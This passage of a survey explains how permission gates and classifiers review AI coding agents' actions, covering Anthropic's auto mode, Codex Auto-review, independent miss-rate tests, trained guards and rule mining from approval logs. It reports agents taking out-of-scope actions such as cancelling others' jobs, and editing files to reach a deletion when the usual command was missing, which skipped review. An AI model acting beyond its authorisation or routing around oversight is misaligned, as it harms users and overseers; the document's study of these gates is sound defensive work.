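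Anthropic later compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than an experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

### Auto-review in Codex

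OpenAI's gate reviews fewer actions because Codex sends it only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, which made up 720 of the 10,000 in the snapshot described earlier. In their April 2026 post, Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions stopped for human approval roughly 200 times less often than in manual mode.

The reviewer also receives more information about each action. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it sees the user's messages and the agent's visible messages and tool results, and OpenAI withholds only the agent's private reasoning. The reviewer can run read-only checks, so it could look up who owns a branch before approving its deletion. But it may also see text that an attacker has planted in a tool result, as well as the agent's arguments for the action.

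Auto-review denied 90.3% of a set of synthetic overeager actions and missed 9.7%. This doesn't show that it is better than auto mode, which missed 17%, because OpenAI generated its test cases and Anthropic took its 52 from real sessions. Trębacz and colleagues also don't give the size of the synthetic set.

Auto-review approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved. This shows that it rarely stops actions users would allow, but it is weaker evidence of safety, because users approve nearly everything.

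### The test on 128 ambiguous tasks

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reported the first independent test of auto mode. The miss rate was 81%, compared with 17% in Anthropic's own test, but the two tests differ in almost every respect.

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests for four kinds of routine operations work: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. They varied how directly each request was worded, how many targets it covered and whether it concerned production systems. The clearest requests named a single job to cancel, while the vaguest mentioned that "the stale jobs" in a range of ticket numbers could use attention. For each task, an answer key listed the targets the agent was allowed to change.

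The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond the answer key. Auto mode let 115 of those through.

| Actions counted | Unauthorised actions let through | Authorised actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |
| Actions the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

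The file edits are partly a product of the test's design, because its simulated systems kept their records in files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored object, it often edited the list of objects instead, and auto mode allows most edits inside the project without review. In many real projects, editing such a list would delete nothing. But in projects where files do control live systems, this lack of review is a real gap.

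These edits account for 44% of the misses but only about 11 of the 64 percentage points between the two studies' miss rates, because the miss rate without them is still 70%. Most of the remaining gap probably exists because Ji and colleagues used harder cases. They deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic's 52 actions had been alarming enough for somebody to object. Ji and colleagues say the two rates aren't directly comparable.

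The 142 actions may also not all have deserved a block. Ji and colleagues describe their answer key as a mechanical application of what the user said. But they removed the word "my" from some requests, and the key still permitted changes only to the user's own jobs. Yang and colleagues reran these tasks and found that most of the violated restrictions appeared nowhere in the request or the tool results.

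Even so, the classifier was partly at fault, because its prompt treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Applying that rule strictly would have blocked many of these actions. Anthropic had warned in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. The 81% is best read as evidence about such ambiguous cases, and is a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary work.

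Other companies' gates have the same problem. In their rerun, published in November 2026, Yang and colleagues used newer versions of three coding agents. Claude Code's gate missed 54% of out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's missed 80% and Codex's missed 93%. Each gate judged its own agent's actions, so these figures aren't a ranking of the products. Adding the scope sentences described earlier cut the miss rates to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and 20–26% for Codex.

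One finding by Yang and colleagues bears on Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results from such a gate. They had several models check actions using the same procedure. Even when told the permitted scope, the models missed 60% of the out-of-scope job cancellations, because a command that contains only a job number doesn't show whose job it is. Adding the tool results cut the miss rate to 4%. But those results contained no planted instructions, so the test doesn't measure the risk Anthropic wanted to avoid.

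A model that weighs several considerations can also let one of them outweigh a clear limit. Codex's reviewer rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. When the scope was stated, it approved 16 of the 30 medium-risk actions it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because they seemed small or reversible.

### Commands whose text hides their effects

A model can interpret a request correctly and still be unable to predict what a command will do. The command `make clean` runs whatever steps the project's Makefile, a file of build instructions, lists under "clean". In one project it deletes temporary files, and in another it could delete the source code. The auto-mode classifier can read the Makefile's contents if the agent wrote the file, because they appear in an earlier tool call, but not if the file already existed.

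*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate called Caper. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command in the workspace with the network off, and records what changed. A model then reads a short report of the changes and decides whether to allow the command. If it does, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the snapshot.

Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file, each paired with a harmless task that had the same request and command. When auto mode ran with a substitute classifier model from OpenAI, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. When Caper replaced the classifier and used the same OpenAI model, harm occurred in 6.9%.

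In a simpler test setup, Caper's model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins when it had no report, presumably because it could not rule out a hidden danger, but only 1.0% when it had one. Better evidence therefore reduced both kinds of error, which a stricter threshold can't do. However, the method only suits effects that software can undo, so it can't try out a message to a customer or a change on a remote server first.

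### Guards trained on labelled actions

Auto mode and Auto-review use general-purpose models with written instructions. The alternative is to train a model specifically for the job, using example actions labeled with the right decision.

Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, describe a way to produce such examples in bulk. The researchers, who work at Amazon's cloud division, start from a template such as "each transfer must not exceed a limit" and fill in the details for a simulated company. Their training process then repeats these steps:

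1. One model writes requests, some of which are meant to lead to a violation.
2. A second model, which hasn't received the policy, proposes a tool call for each request.
3. Software runs the call in a test environment that it can reset.
4. Another model labels the call as compliant or violating. The researchers keep only calls that an executable check can also classify.
5. They train the guard on equal numbers of both kinds.

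After each round, the system saves request-writing strategies that help calls get past the guard, to use in later rounds. In every violating test case, the agent uses a permitted tool in a forbidden way, so the guard can't detect these violations by memorising a list of bad tools.

The guard is a version of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. After ten rounds, Shang and colleagues tested it on 1,070 cases from simulated companies that it had not trained on. Half of the cases involved violations.

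| Gate | Cases in which a violation got through | Harmless cases blocked or refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent itself, with the policy in its prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with written instructions | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 8.2% | 7.5% |

Training more than halved the violations the guard missed but doubled the harmless cases it blocked. Compared with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, the trained guard let through 2.3 percentage points fewer violations and blocked 2.3 points more harmless cases. On a second set of 304 cases, from types of company absent from the training data, it did better than Haiku on both measures.

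One objection to using a model as the judge is that software can enforce a rule like a $500 transfer limit without one. Shang and colleagues agree that a company should use an executable check where it has a complete one, and their guard is meant for policies that exist only as text. But an executable check could decide every case in their main test, and they didn't compare the guard with a full set of such checks. The results therefore show how closely a model can imitate rules that software could apply exactly, and give little evidence about policies that nobody could turn into code.

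Trained guards can also do badly on unfamiliar cases. On an outside benchmark of longer tasks, the guard from AgentPolicyForge blocked at least one action in 12 of 18 harmless runs, compared with 11 before training. These runs averaged about 15 calls each, so even a modest error rate per call would lead to a wrongly blocked action in many of them.

TS-Guard, the model in *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026), had a similar difficulty. The researchers trained it on about 2,200 labelled steps to judge whether the user's request was harmful, whether the proposed action was connected to an attack and whether the action was safe. On steps from the AgentDojo benchmark, none of which were in its training data, it caught 89% of the unsafe ones and judged 92% of all the steps correctly. In the Caper tests, where the danger lay inside a tool, it blocked the harmful command in 8.8% of dangerous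 tasks and the harmless version in 8.8% of the twin tasks, because it had no information that distinguished them.

Trained guards still depend on rules that people write. The guard from AgentPolicyForge reads a written policy for each decision, and the labels for TS-Guard follow written guidelines. But part of the criterion is now in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If such a guard blocks a harmless payment to a landlord, there may be no written rule that caused the mistake. Its owner can still reword the policy, or collect more examples and train the guard again.

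## The case for rules learned from logged decisions

A log of past decisions shows which actions people let an agent take. A team's written policy may be out of date or omit many of the commands the agent uses, but the log includes every request that came up. Software can look for patterns in those decisions and propose general rules. Unlike the weights of a trained guard model, these rules can be short enough for a person to read.

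Suppose a developer has approved 40 test runs and 25 pushes to feature branches, where changes await review. Software could turn those 65 approvals into two rules. The developer doesn't have to predict which commands the agent will need or learn the quirks of a rule language. If the team switches to another test program, approvals of the new program will appear in the log, and the software can propose a rule for it and retire the old one.

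Ordinary software can apply learned rules, so they keep the consistency, low cost and traceability of hand-written ones.

Researchers worked on this problem long before AI agents, because companies have to decide which employees may open which files. *Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining* (Cotrini Jimenez, 2019) describes how such policies become convoluted as administrators keep editing them by hand. Employees quickly notice a missing permission, but they have little reason to report one they don't need. Software can use logs to find the permissions nobody uses and derive a tighter policy than the manual one.

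### How software turns a log into rules

Policy mining means deriving access rules from records of who did what. The rules usually refer to attributes, such as an employee's department or a file's type, rather than individual names. In a small example from Cotrini Jimenez, every employee and every permission has a department label. A single rule grants an employee a permission when the two labels match, and it still works when a new employee joins.

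Xu and Stoller (2013), in *Mining Attribute-based Access Control Policies*, presented what they believed was the first algorithm for mining rules of this kind. The algorithm picks one entry from an existing list of permissions, writes a rule that fits it, and then loosens the rule to cover more entries. It repeats this until its rules cover the whole list, then merges and simplifies them and keeps the best.

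When the list is complete, the algorithm can reject any loosened rule that grants something outside it. A log is less complete, since a missing entry may only mean that nobody has needed that permission yet. Xu and Stoller (2014), in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, adapted the method to logs that record only the operations people carried out. Their version tolerates some extra permissions but counts them against the policy:

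Cost = size of the rules + w₁ × extra permissions per user + w₂ × share of logged use left uncovered

The administrator chooses the weights w₁ and w₂, and a lower cost is better. The size term favours few, short rules. The last term lets the algorithm leave out rare entries, which may be mistakes.

Some logs also record refusals. Cotrini Jimenez assumes such a log and presents Rhapsody, an algorithm he and his colleagues designed for sparse logs, where most possible requests never appear. It is guaranteed to find all the rules that are "significant, reliable, and succinct". Roughly, such a rule has enough support in the log, grants little that it shouldn't, and has no needless conditions.

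Refusals also make the seed method simpler. The software can keep loosening a rule until it would allow something that somebody refused.

### A log of ten entries

Suppose an agent has asked a developer for permission ten times. The developer approved nine requests and refused one, which was to push to `main`, the branch the team releases software from.

| Entries | Command | Branch | Forced | Decision |
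| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–5 | `git push` | Feature | No | Approved |
| 6–7 | `npm test` | Feature | No | Approved |
| 8–9 | `npm test` | Main | No | Approved |
| 10 | `git push` | Main | No | Refused |

The software takes entry 1 as its seed. The narrowest rule that fits has three conditions: the command is `git push`, the branch is a feature branch, and the push isn't forced. The software removes these conditions one at a time, and puts a condition back if the wider rule would allow entry 10.

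| Condition removed | Resulting rule | Allows entry 10? | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not forced | Any `git push` to a feature branch | No | Leave it out |
| Feature branch | Any `git push` | Yes | Put it back |
| `git push` | Any command on a feature branch | No | Leave it out |

The final rule, "allow any command on a feature branch", covers entries 1 to 7. The software then takes entry 8 as a new seed and produces "allow `npm test` on any branch". Each rule has one condition, and together they cover all nine approvals and exclude the refusal.

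The first rule is still too broad. It allows a forced push to a feature branch and a command that deletes the whole project folder while a feature branch is open. The developer approved neither, but the log has no refusal that would rule them out. If the developer had once refused a forced push to a feature branch, the software would have kept the "not forced" condition.

### The same log without the refusal

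If we delete entry 10 and run the software again, it removes all three conditions because the log no longer contains a refusal. The resulting rule allows every action, including a push to `main`. Judged only by the log, the rule is perfect because it covers all nine approvals, contradicts no refusal and couldn't be any shorter.

Xu and Stoller's penalty for extra permissions can prevent this, but only if someone chooses a suitable weight. The example has six possible kinds of action: forced and unforced pushes to each type of branch, and tests on each type. The shortened log contains three of them. In a simplified version of the formula, a set of rules has a score equal to its number of conditions plus the weight, w, times the number of extra kinds of action it allows. Lower scores are better.

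| Rules | Conditions | Extra kinds allowed | Cost if w = 0.25 | Cost if w = 1 | Cost if w = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow everything | 0 | 3 | 0.75 | 3 | 9 |
| Allow anything unforced | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 4 |
| Allow tests, and unforced actions on feature branches | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With a weight of 0.25, allowing everything scores best. With a weight of 1, the best-scoring rule still allows an ordinary push to `main`. With a weight of 3, the narrowest rules score best, and they would block every push to `main`, even when the developer would have agreed to it. The right weight can't be determined from the log.

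The extra permissions are also hard to count outside a toy example, because nobody can list every possible shell command the way a company can list its employees and files.

Logs of agent approvals contain few refusals. If users approve 97% of prompts, as Anthropic found for Claude Code, a thousand prompts will yield about 30 refusals, spread over many kinds of command. Users also can't refuse actions the agent has never attempted, which probably include most of the worst ones.

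One solution is to use the log only to make an existing policy stricter. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues) presents a way to do this for Amazon's cloud services. The method uses a record of what an application has accessed to compute a more restrictive version of a hand-written policy. If the record is incomplete, the likely mistake is to block something useful.

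Another solution is to limit what the software may propose. The Claude Code tool that Masaoka tried discards every call that changes anything, so it never proposes a rule about pushes, even if the user has often approved them. In effect, a person's general judgement about which commands are safe substitutes for the missing refusals.

### Where a language model helps

A language model has background knowledge that a ten-entry log lacks, such as the risk of forced pushes. It could use this to propose better rules, though it might also invent bad ones.

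Kumar, Sundaram and Sural (2026), in *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs*, tested how much of the work to give to a model. They tried three arrangements:

- a model read the raw log and wrote the rules;
- a model did the same after software had removed repeated entries;
- a fixed mining script found the rules, while a model wrote the code to read the log and later explained the rules in plain English.

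The third arrangement is called LANTERN. The model alone did reasonably well on logs of up to 400 entries, but beyond about 500 its rules covered less and less of the log. Removing repeated entries raised that limit to about 700. At 10,000 entries, neither of the model-only arrangements produced any rules, while the script finished in 12 seconds.

In a simulated company with attribute-based rules, LANTERN covered every logged permission once the log had about 600 to 800 entries. In another, where the permissions belonged to individual files, coverage levelled off at 80–89%. Kumar and colleagues attribute the uncovered permissions to one-off grants that followed no pattern.

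Coverage is a weak test of safety, because a rule that allowed everything would score 100%. The script found ten rules in a log of 2,000 entries but only two in a log of 10,000, and coverage can't show whether those two rules are concise or too broad. The researchers also kept only about 1% of refusals when they generated the logs for the attribute-based company.

A newer model could probably handle longer logs, but a script would still be cheaper and would give the same rules each time. A second model rated the plain-English explanations 90% to 99.8% accurate on average, depending on the set of rules. The lowest score was for a set of three rules, where the explanation merged two that overlapped. A manager who approved that explanation would have approved slightly different rules from the ones the software enforced.

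The same researchers later gave the model a larger role and measured how often the resulting rules allowed too much. In *Generation, Not Selection* (2026), Kumar, Sundaram and Sural wrote nine rules for each of two simulated companies, one in general IT and one in finance. They generated five logs per company, each with 2,000 approvals and 600 refusals, and held back a fifth of the entries for testing.

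They compared four ways of proposing candidate rules, which don't yet affect any decision. The first loosened a single entry, as in the ten-entry example. The second took two or three approved entries and kept only the conditions they shared. The third had Claude Opus 5 propose rules, and the fourth combined its proposals with the shared-conditions method. For all four, the same software discarded candidates that allowed any action refused in the log, then picked a small set that covered the approved ones.

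| Source of candidates | True rules recovered (IT / finance) | Rules in final policy (IT / finance) | False grants (IT / finance) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loosening one entry | 54% / 58% | 41 / 45 | 9.3% / 11.0% |
| Shared conditions | 80% / 93% | 15 / 11 | 4.8% / 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91% / 82% | 8 / 9 | 0.3% / 0.3% |
| Opus 5 and shared conditions | 96% / 98% | 10 / 9 | 1.3% / 0.2% |

A true rule counts as recovered if some candidate covers at least 90% of the approvals that the rule covers. False grants are the share of held-back refusals that the final policy would allow. Each log had only 120 held-back refusals, so one mistake adds 0.8 percentage points, and the smallest differences in the last column mean little.

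Loosening one entry did badly because every request includes details unrelated to its approval. An approved request might come from a contractor in a particular region using a company laptop. If the software removes the wrong condition early, every further removal may then allow a request that was refused, so the region stays in the rule. The final policies averaged 41 to 45 rules, which is a lot to read when the company's actual policy has nine.

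Comparing several entries removes many of these accidental details, but only if there are enough examples. The rarest rule in each IT log covered only 6 to 12 approved requests. A model can use the meanings of the words to propose that contractors may use the sandbox, even if the log shows only three cases. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the names in one IT log with meaningless codes, the model's rule recovery fell from 100% to 33%. The same replacement didn't change recovery in a finance log where every rule had plenty of examples.

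In the model's first attempt, 53% of its proposed rules would have allowed an action that the log recorded as refused. The figure fell to 27% after the researchers showed the model which refusals its rejected rules had matched. The software discarded every such rule before choosing the final policy, so these mistakes did no harm.

But that filter can use only the refusals in the log, so the ten-entry problem can recur in a log 200 times as large. In one IT run with a log that size, a true rule and a broader one covered the same 54 approvals, and neither allowed any logged refusal. The broader rule ended up in the policy and allowed one of the 120 held-back refusals.

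Refusals made up 23% of these logs, and each correctly followed a written rule. In Claude Code, refusals make up about 3% of answers to prompts, and some of the approvals are careless, so rules mined from a real agent's log would probably allow more actions than these figures suggest.

### Rules learned from an agent's normal work

Some researchers have applied the same idea to agents directly. Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuardian*, learn what an agent normally does and block everything else. Their system works roughly as follows:

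1. During a trial period, called staging, users give the agent ordinary tasks while software records its tool calls.
2. The software groups similar inputs to each tool.
3. For each group, it writes a text pattern that matches the inputs, along with limits on features such as input length, running time and time of day. A model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, merges overlapping patterns.
4. It records the order in which the agent used its tools.

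After staging, the gate allows a call only if the input matches a pattern, the other features stay within their limits and the agent is using its tools in a familiar order. For example, an agent that has always listed the files in a folder before reading one can't go straight to reading. The check on order can catch a harmful sequence of calls that each look harmless alone.

This log contains no refusals. Abaev and colleagues assume that nothing misleading happens during staging, so they treat every recorded action as acceptable. An administrator can remove rare inputs or review them by hand. If a harmful action remains in the log, the software learns to allow it, which gives an attacker a reason to corrupt the log.

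The researchers tested the system on two applications, a research assistant and an IT support agent. For each, they used 60 ordinary requests for staging, then tested 40 more and 10 misleading ones. The gate caught 18 of the 20 misleading requests and wrongly blocked 8 of the 80 ordinary ones. It also flagged another 6 ordinary requests that failed because the agent's model invented file names or chose irrelevant tools.

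With only 20 misleading requests, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Some of the requests were easy to detect, such as one with a malformed email address. These easy cases give little evidence about how often a harmful action that looks like normal work would be missed.

The amount of data mattered a great deal. With only 10 recorded requests, the software produced patterns that matched practically any text. With 60, one of the patterns for writing files became much more specific. Even so, a larger log doesn't guarantee a narrow rule. Abaev and colleagues print this pattern for the files that the research assistant may read:

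`\./(Cars/[^\s]*|AI/ai\-[^\s]*\-2025|[^\s]*)\.txt`

The software's developers describe the rule it produced as limiting the agent to text files in the folders `Cars` and `AI`. But the vertical bars separate alternatives, and the last alternative, `[^\s]*`, matches any path without spaces. As printed, the rule allows the agent to read text files in any folder. Even the software's developers can therefore misread a rule that is readable in principle.

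The same policy allows reading only between 07:33 and 20:25, because those were the earliest and latest times in the log. The software cannot distinguish a real restriction from a coincidence, so an employee who works late would set off a false alarm.

In *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, Sidik and Rokach (2026) work at a coarser level, trying to learn which tools an agent needs for each type of task. An agent that only summarises documents doesn't need a shell, so their system, AgentWarden, hides the shell from it. The learned part is a small neural network, not a set of readable rules. It chooses among 17 tools for six types of task, and its training score rises when the agent succeeds and falls when tools go unused or another check blocks a call.

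Sidik and Rokach's design calls for training a network on the system's audit log, but so far the training has not worked well. In production tests, both trained versions offered the agent only one tool, memory search, for every type of task. Sidik and Rokach blame training in a simulation that rewarded the network for offering few tools. AgentWarden now detects this failure and falls back on hand-written rules, and they plan to retrain the network on real sessions.

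Coverage counts only approved actions, so it favours a rule that allows everything. A score that mainly penalises unused tools has the opposite problem, because it favours a policy that allows almost nothing.

### Learning from a model's verdicts

If people supply too few refusals, a model could supply them. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a gate that learns from the verdicts of its own model, called the judge. Rules handle the actions they match, and the judge handles the rest.

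Some dangerous commands contain a recognisable piece of text, such as the option that makes a cloud storage folder public. When the judge flags such a command, the software turns that text into a new rule. The gate can then flag later commands that contain the same text without calling the judge. Because these rules flag dangers, one that is too broad is more likely to cause false alarms than to let something harmful through.

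Other commands can be harmless or harmful even when they are worded identically. An engineer fixing a fault may run `kubectl get secret` to read a password, and a thief may run the same command to steal it. Yang argues, based partly on a test of hand-written rules, that no rule can separate such cases. For these cases, AgentTrust stores precedents, which are earlier actions with their verdicts, and gives the judge similar ones to consider.

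The judge still has to decide each new case. When Yang had the software copy the verdict of the most similar precedent, it was right about 58% of the time, little better than always giving the most common answer. The precedent most similar to a theft was often a harmless command with nearly the same text.

A judge that learns from its own verdicts can repeat its mistakes. AgentTrust therefore admits a precedent only when two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, independently reach the same verdict. Yang tested this condition on 98 actions whose danger depended on intent.

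| Precedents given to the judge | Correct verdicts |
| --- | --- |
| None | 70% |
| The judge's own verdicts | 72% |
| Only verdicts on which two judges agreed | 84% |
| Known correct verdicts | 79% |

The two-judge condition admitted 62% of the possible precedents and raised the share of correct ones from 70% to 97%, which is good evidence that filtering a log before learning from it can help. Oddly, the filtered verdicts did better than known correct ones, which Yang had expected to set the upper limit. The difference is only about five cases, so it may be chance. The two judges also come from the same company, and requiring them to agree won't catch any mistakes they share.

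Yang then simulated the whole loop on 30 streams of 1,500 actions, using previously recorded verdicts. The share of actions that needed the judge fell from 50% to 44% as the software learned rules. Accuracy on the intent-dependent actions rose from 71% to 80%, while overall accuracy rose only from 84% to 85%.

The two-judge condition applies to precedents but not to learned rules. It is strange to be less careful with the rules, because a wrong rule decides every matching action by itself, while a wrong precedent is one piece of evidence that the judge can disregard.

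### What people's past choices can predict

A log may also contain enough about one person to predict their next decision. Wu and colleagues tested this most directly, with the prototype for data-sharing permissions introduced earlier. They recruited 205 adults in the United States through an online research platform. Each participant answered 20 questions about whether an imaginary assistant could share particular data, such as a passport number with a travel-booking tool. The possible answers were "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" and "never".

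The prototype was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time on its more confident predictions. Answers from one to four of a person's earlier queries improved its accuracy by 10.8% compared with having no history for that person.

Prediction works because many people decide consistently, but how many do depends on the type of data. About 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything when the data concerned entertainment or a smart home. For shopping, finance and travel, 32% to 44% did. Within travel, participants chose "always" for 44% of requests involving a calendar but only 18% of those involving a cloud drive, which in these scenarios held documents such as passport scans, so one rule for all travel data would often be wrong.

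On average, participants chose "always" for 33.8% of requests and "never" for 10.7%, so more than half the time they wanted the assistant to ask again. If a log records these answers only as yes or no, software may turn a one-time approval into a permanent rule that the person chose not to give.

Five of the 20 questions included data that the task didn't need. When participants mistakenly thought this data was necessary, they agreed to share it 78% of the time, and 97% of participants shared more than they had to at least once. The 85.1% measures how well the prototype matches people's choices, including the careless ones, so a version that predicted these participants perfectly would share the same unnecessary data.

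## The case for approving rules instead of actions

One way to catch the careless choices in a log is to show the person the general rule behind their past approvals and ask whether it should apply from now on.

Suppose an agent triggers 300 similar approval prompts in a month, and the developer spends three seconds on each, or 15 minutes in total. In the same time, the developer could examine one rule that covers all 300 actions, work out what else it matches, and ask a colleague about the doubtful cases.

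Approving rules also puts less time pressure on the developer. A prompt for a single action appears while the agent is waiting, which gives the developer a reason to say yes quickly. The developer can review a proposed rule later that day, or send it to a security specialist, who would never have time to look at 300 prompts.

An approved rule also stays in a file, where other people can read it, question it and delete it. Approving a single action leaves at most a log entry, and deleting that entry doesn't undo the action.

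The risk is that one mistaken approval covers many actions, as with the rules that allow every command beginning with `python`. The case for approving rules therefore depends on how well users judge each rule. People disagree about this, but software can at least give users more information.

### From candidate to enforced rule

Promotion turns a candidate rule into one the gate enforces. A full version has seven steps. In an invented example, a developer has approved 25 pushes to feature branches.

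1. **Proposal.** Software drafts a candidate from the log: "allow `git push` to any branch except `main`".
2. **Conflict check.** Software looks for actions on which the candidate and an existing rule disagree. The team already has a rule that asks before any forced push, and a forced push to a feature branch matches both rules. The developer limits the candidate to unforced pushes.
3. **Replay.** Software runs the candidate over logged actions. It would have removed all 25 prompts, but it would also have allowed a push to a branch called `release`, which the developer had refused. The developer adds that branch to the exceptions.
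4. **Trial without effect.** For two weeks, the gate records what the candidate would have decided, while the developer still answers every prompt.
5. **Approval.** A person reads the final rule together with the results of the earlier steps, and accepts or rejects it.
6. **Enforcement within a stated scope.** The gate applies the rule in this project and nowhere else.
7. **Withdrawal.** When the team starts releasing software from feature branches, someone switches the rule off and the prompts return.

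Replay is quick because the data already exists. But the software drafted the rule to fit that data, so a trial on new actions is a fairer test. None of the systems below has all seven steps.

### Two precedents from Linux

SELinux and AppArmor are security systems that limit what each program on a Linux computer can do. Both come with tools that draft rules from a log.

SELinux attaches labels to programs and files, and its rules specify which labelled programs may use which labelled files. When it refuses an operation, it records the refusal. A tool called audit2allow reads those records and drafts rules that would have allowed the operations. Srivastava and Walsh (2010), in *audit2allow(1)*, give this example of its output:

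`allow myapp_t etc_t:file { getattr open read };`

The rule lets programs labelled `myapp_t` open and read every file labelled `etc_t`, a label that covers many system settings files. The program may have needed only one of those files.

A drafted rule has no effect until the administrator loads it with a separate command, and the administrator is supposed to review and edit it first. Srivastava and Walsh warn against "blindly implementing the sometimes broad changes" that the tool recommends, and suggest that a new, narrower label is often better. Red Hat's *Allowing Access* recommends the tool only after the administrator has analysed the refusal and found that neither a corrected label nor one of SELinux's built-in switches solves the problem.

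This caution is sensible because the log doesn't show whether a refusal was a mistake. If SELinux stopped a hijacked program from reading a password file, audit2allow could draft a rule that lets the program read it next time.

AppArmor's rules use file paths instead of labels. Its aa-logprof tool goes through logged events that the existing rules don't cover. According to Arch Linux's *aa-logprof(8)*, the administrator can allow, deny or ignore each event, type a different path, or press "g" to widen the suggested one.

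| Key pressed | Path in the rule | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | `/usr/share/themes/foo/bar/baz.gif` | One image |
| "g" once | `/usr/share/themes/foo/bar/*` | Every file in that folder |
| "g" twice | `/usr/share/themes/foo/**` | Everything under `foo` |
| "g" three times | `/usr/share/themes/**` | Everything under `themes` |

The defaults also favour wide rules. When aa-logprof suggests wildcard patterns, it preselects the shortest one. The default answer is "allow" for events logged while AppArmor was only observing. An administrator who accepts every default will probably get rules that cover much more than the program did.

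AppArmor's term for this observing state is complain mode. In SUSE's *Building profiles from the command line*, the administrator drafts a profile, the set of rules for one program, and puts it in complain mode. AppArmor then permits everything but logs whatever the profile would have blocked. The administrator uses the program for days or weeks, updates the profile from the log, and repeats both steps a few times. The administrator then reads the finished profile and switches to enforcement. A single command can disable the profile later.

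This trial shows the administrator only where the profile is too narrow, because AppArmor logs what the profile would have blocked. An action that matches an over-broad rule normally leaves no record. A trial of an allow rule therefore needs to log the matches, so that someone can look for actions they would have refused.

### How coding agents propose rules

Claude Code's "don't ask again" option lets a user approve a proposed rule and put it into effect with one keystroke. The option appears only when the prompt can display everything the rule would allow. Otherwise, the user can approve the action once or write a rule separately. For example, the prompt for a `find` command that deletes files offers only one-time approval.

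Claude Code also tries to keep the saved rule close to what the user saw. If the user approves `git status && npm test`, it saves a rule for `npm test` alone, because `git status` only reads and needs no approval. One approval can save up to five such rules. If an approved file path contains an asterisk, Claude Code marks the asterisk as an ordinary character so that the rule matches only that path.

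But displaying a rule such as `npm test *` is different from displaying every action it matches.

Claude Code applies the saved rule to later sessions, but only in the same code repository. Permission to edit files ends with the session. The `/permissions` dialog lists each rule and the settings file it came from. If the user removes a rule there, it stops applying from the agent's next tool call. Claude Code has no replay or trial for rules.

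The allow-list tool described earlier, `/fewer-permission-prompts`, starts from many actions instead of one. Masaoka found that it ranks candidates by frequency and shows at most 20.

The tool counts actions across all of a user's projects but writes the rules into the current one, so an action that was common in one project can be permitted in another. If a team shares a project's settings file through version control, one person's habits also become rules for their colleagues. The harm is limited because the candidate actions only read data, but they can still expose confidential information.

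When the Codex agent asks to run a command outside the sandbox, it may also propose a prefix rule, and OpenAI tells users to review the prefix carefully. Suppose the agent wants to run `gh pr view 7888`, which displays one proposed code change on GitHub. The prefix `gh pr view` would let it view any proposed change, while `gh` would let it do anything the program can do, including merging changes. The two prompts could look nearly the same to a user in a hurry.

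When a user adds a command to the allow list, Codex saves the rule in the user's personal rules file, so it also applies outside the project where the prompt appeared. Any stricter rules set by an administrator still apply, because Codex follows the strictest matching rule. Letting an agent draft its own rules is also a security risk if someone has misled the agent.

Among these everyday tools, ccmon has the most complete process for turning past approvals into rules. The program answers an agent's permission requests according to rules. In its *Rules editor*, a user can pick an entry from the record of past approvals and press "Promote", and the editor drafts a rule from it. By default, the new rule starts in a dry run, which logs the requests it matches without using the rule to answer them. The user can restrict the rule to certain folders and later switch it off without deleting it.

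Before saving, the user also sees how the rule would apply to the last 5 to 12 decisions, which are too few to find many mistakes. If a user refuses 3% of prompts, as Anthropic's figures suggest, and refusals are spread evenly, there is about a 31% chance that 12 decisions include a refusal and a 14% chance that five do. The dry run is more useful because it can continue for as long as the user likes.

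The editor warns about rules that look dangerous, such as one that allows every shell command in every folder, but the user can save them anyway. It doesn't check for conflicts between rules. The first matching rule applies, so a new allow rule placed above an old deny rule can override part of it.

### How ActGov uses a solver and an administrator

A preview of past actions can't reveal conflicts that haven't happened yet. ActGov, which Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026, uses a solver to search for them.

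The solver needs a limited number of possibilities to search, so ActGov describes every action using a fixed list of facts, each with a few possible values. Software can fill in some facts directly, such as whether the action sends data outward. A model fills in others, such as whether a recipient's address came from the user or from an untrusted web page. ActGov then develops its rules before the agent goes into use:

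1. A model drafts rules from tool descriptions, examples of ordinary tasks and records of attacks.
2. The solver searches for any combination of facts in which the rules would give a decision that violates a fixed safety condition.
3. If the solver finds one, that counterexample prompts a revision. If none exists, the rules pass.
4. The researchers run the agent on practice tasks. Attacks that succeed and ordinary tasks that fail become material for the next draft.
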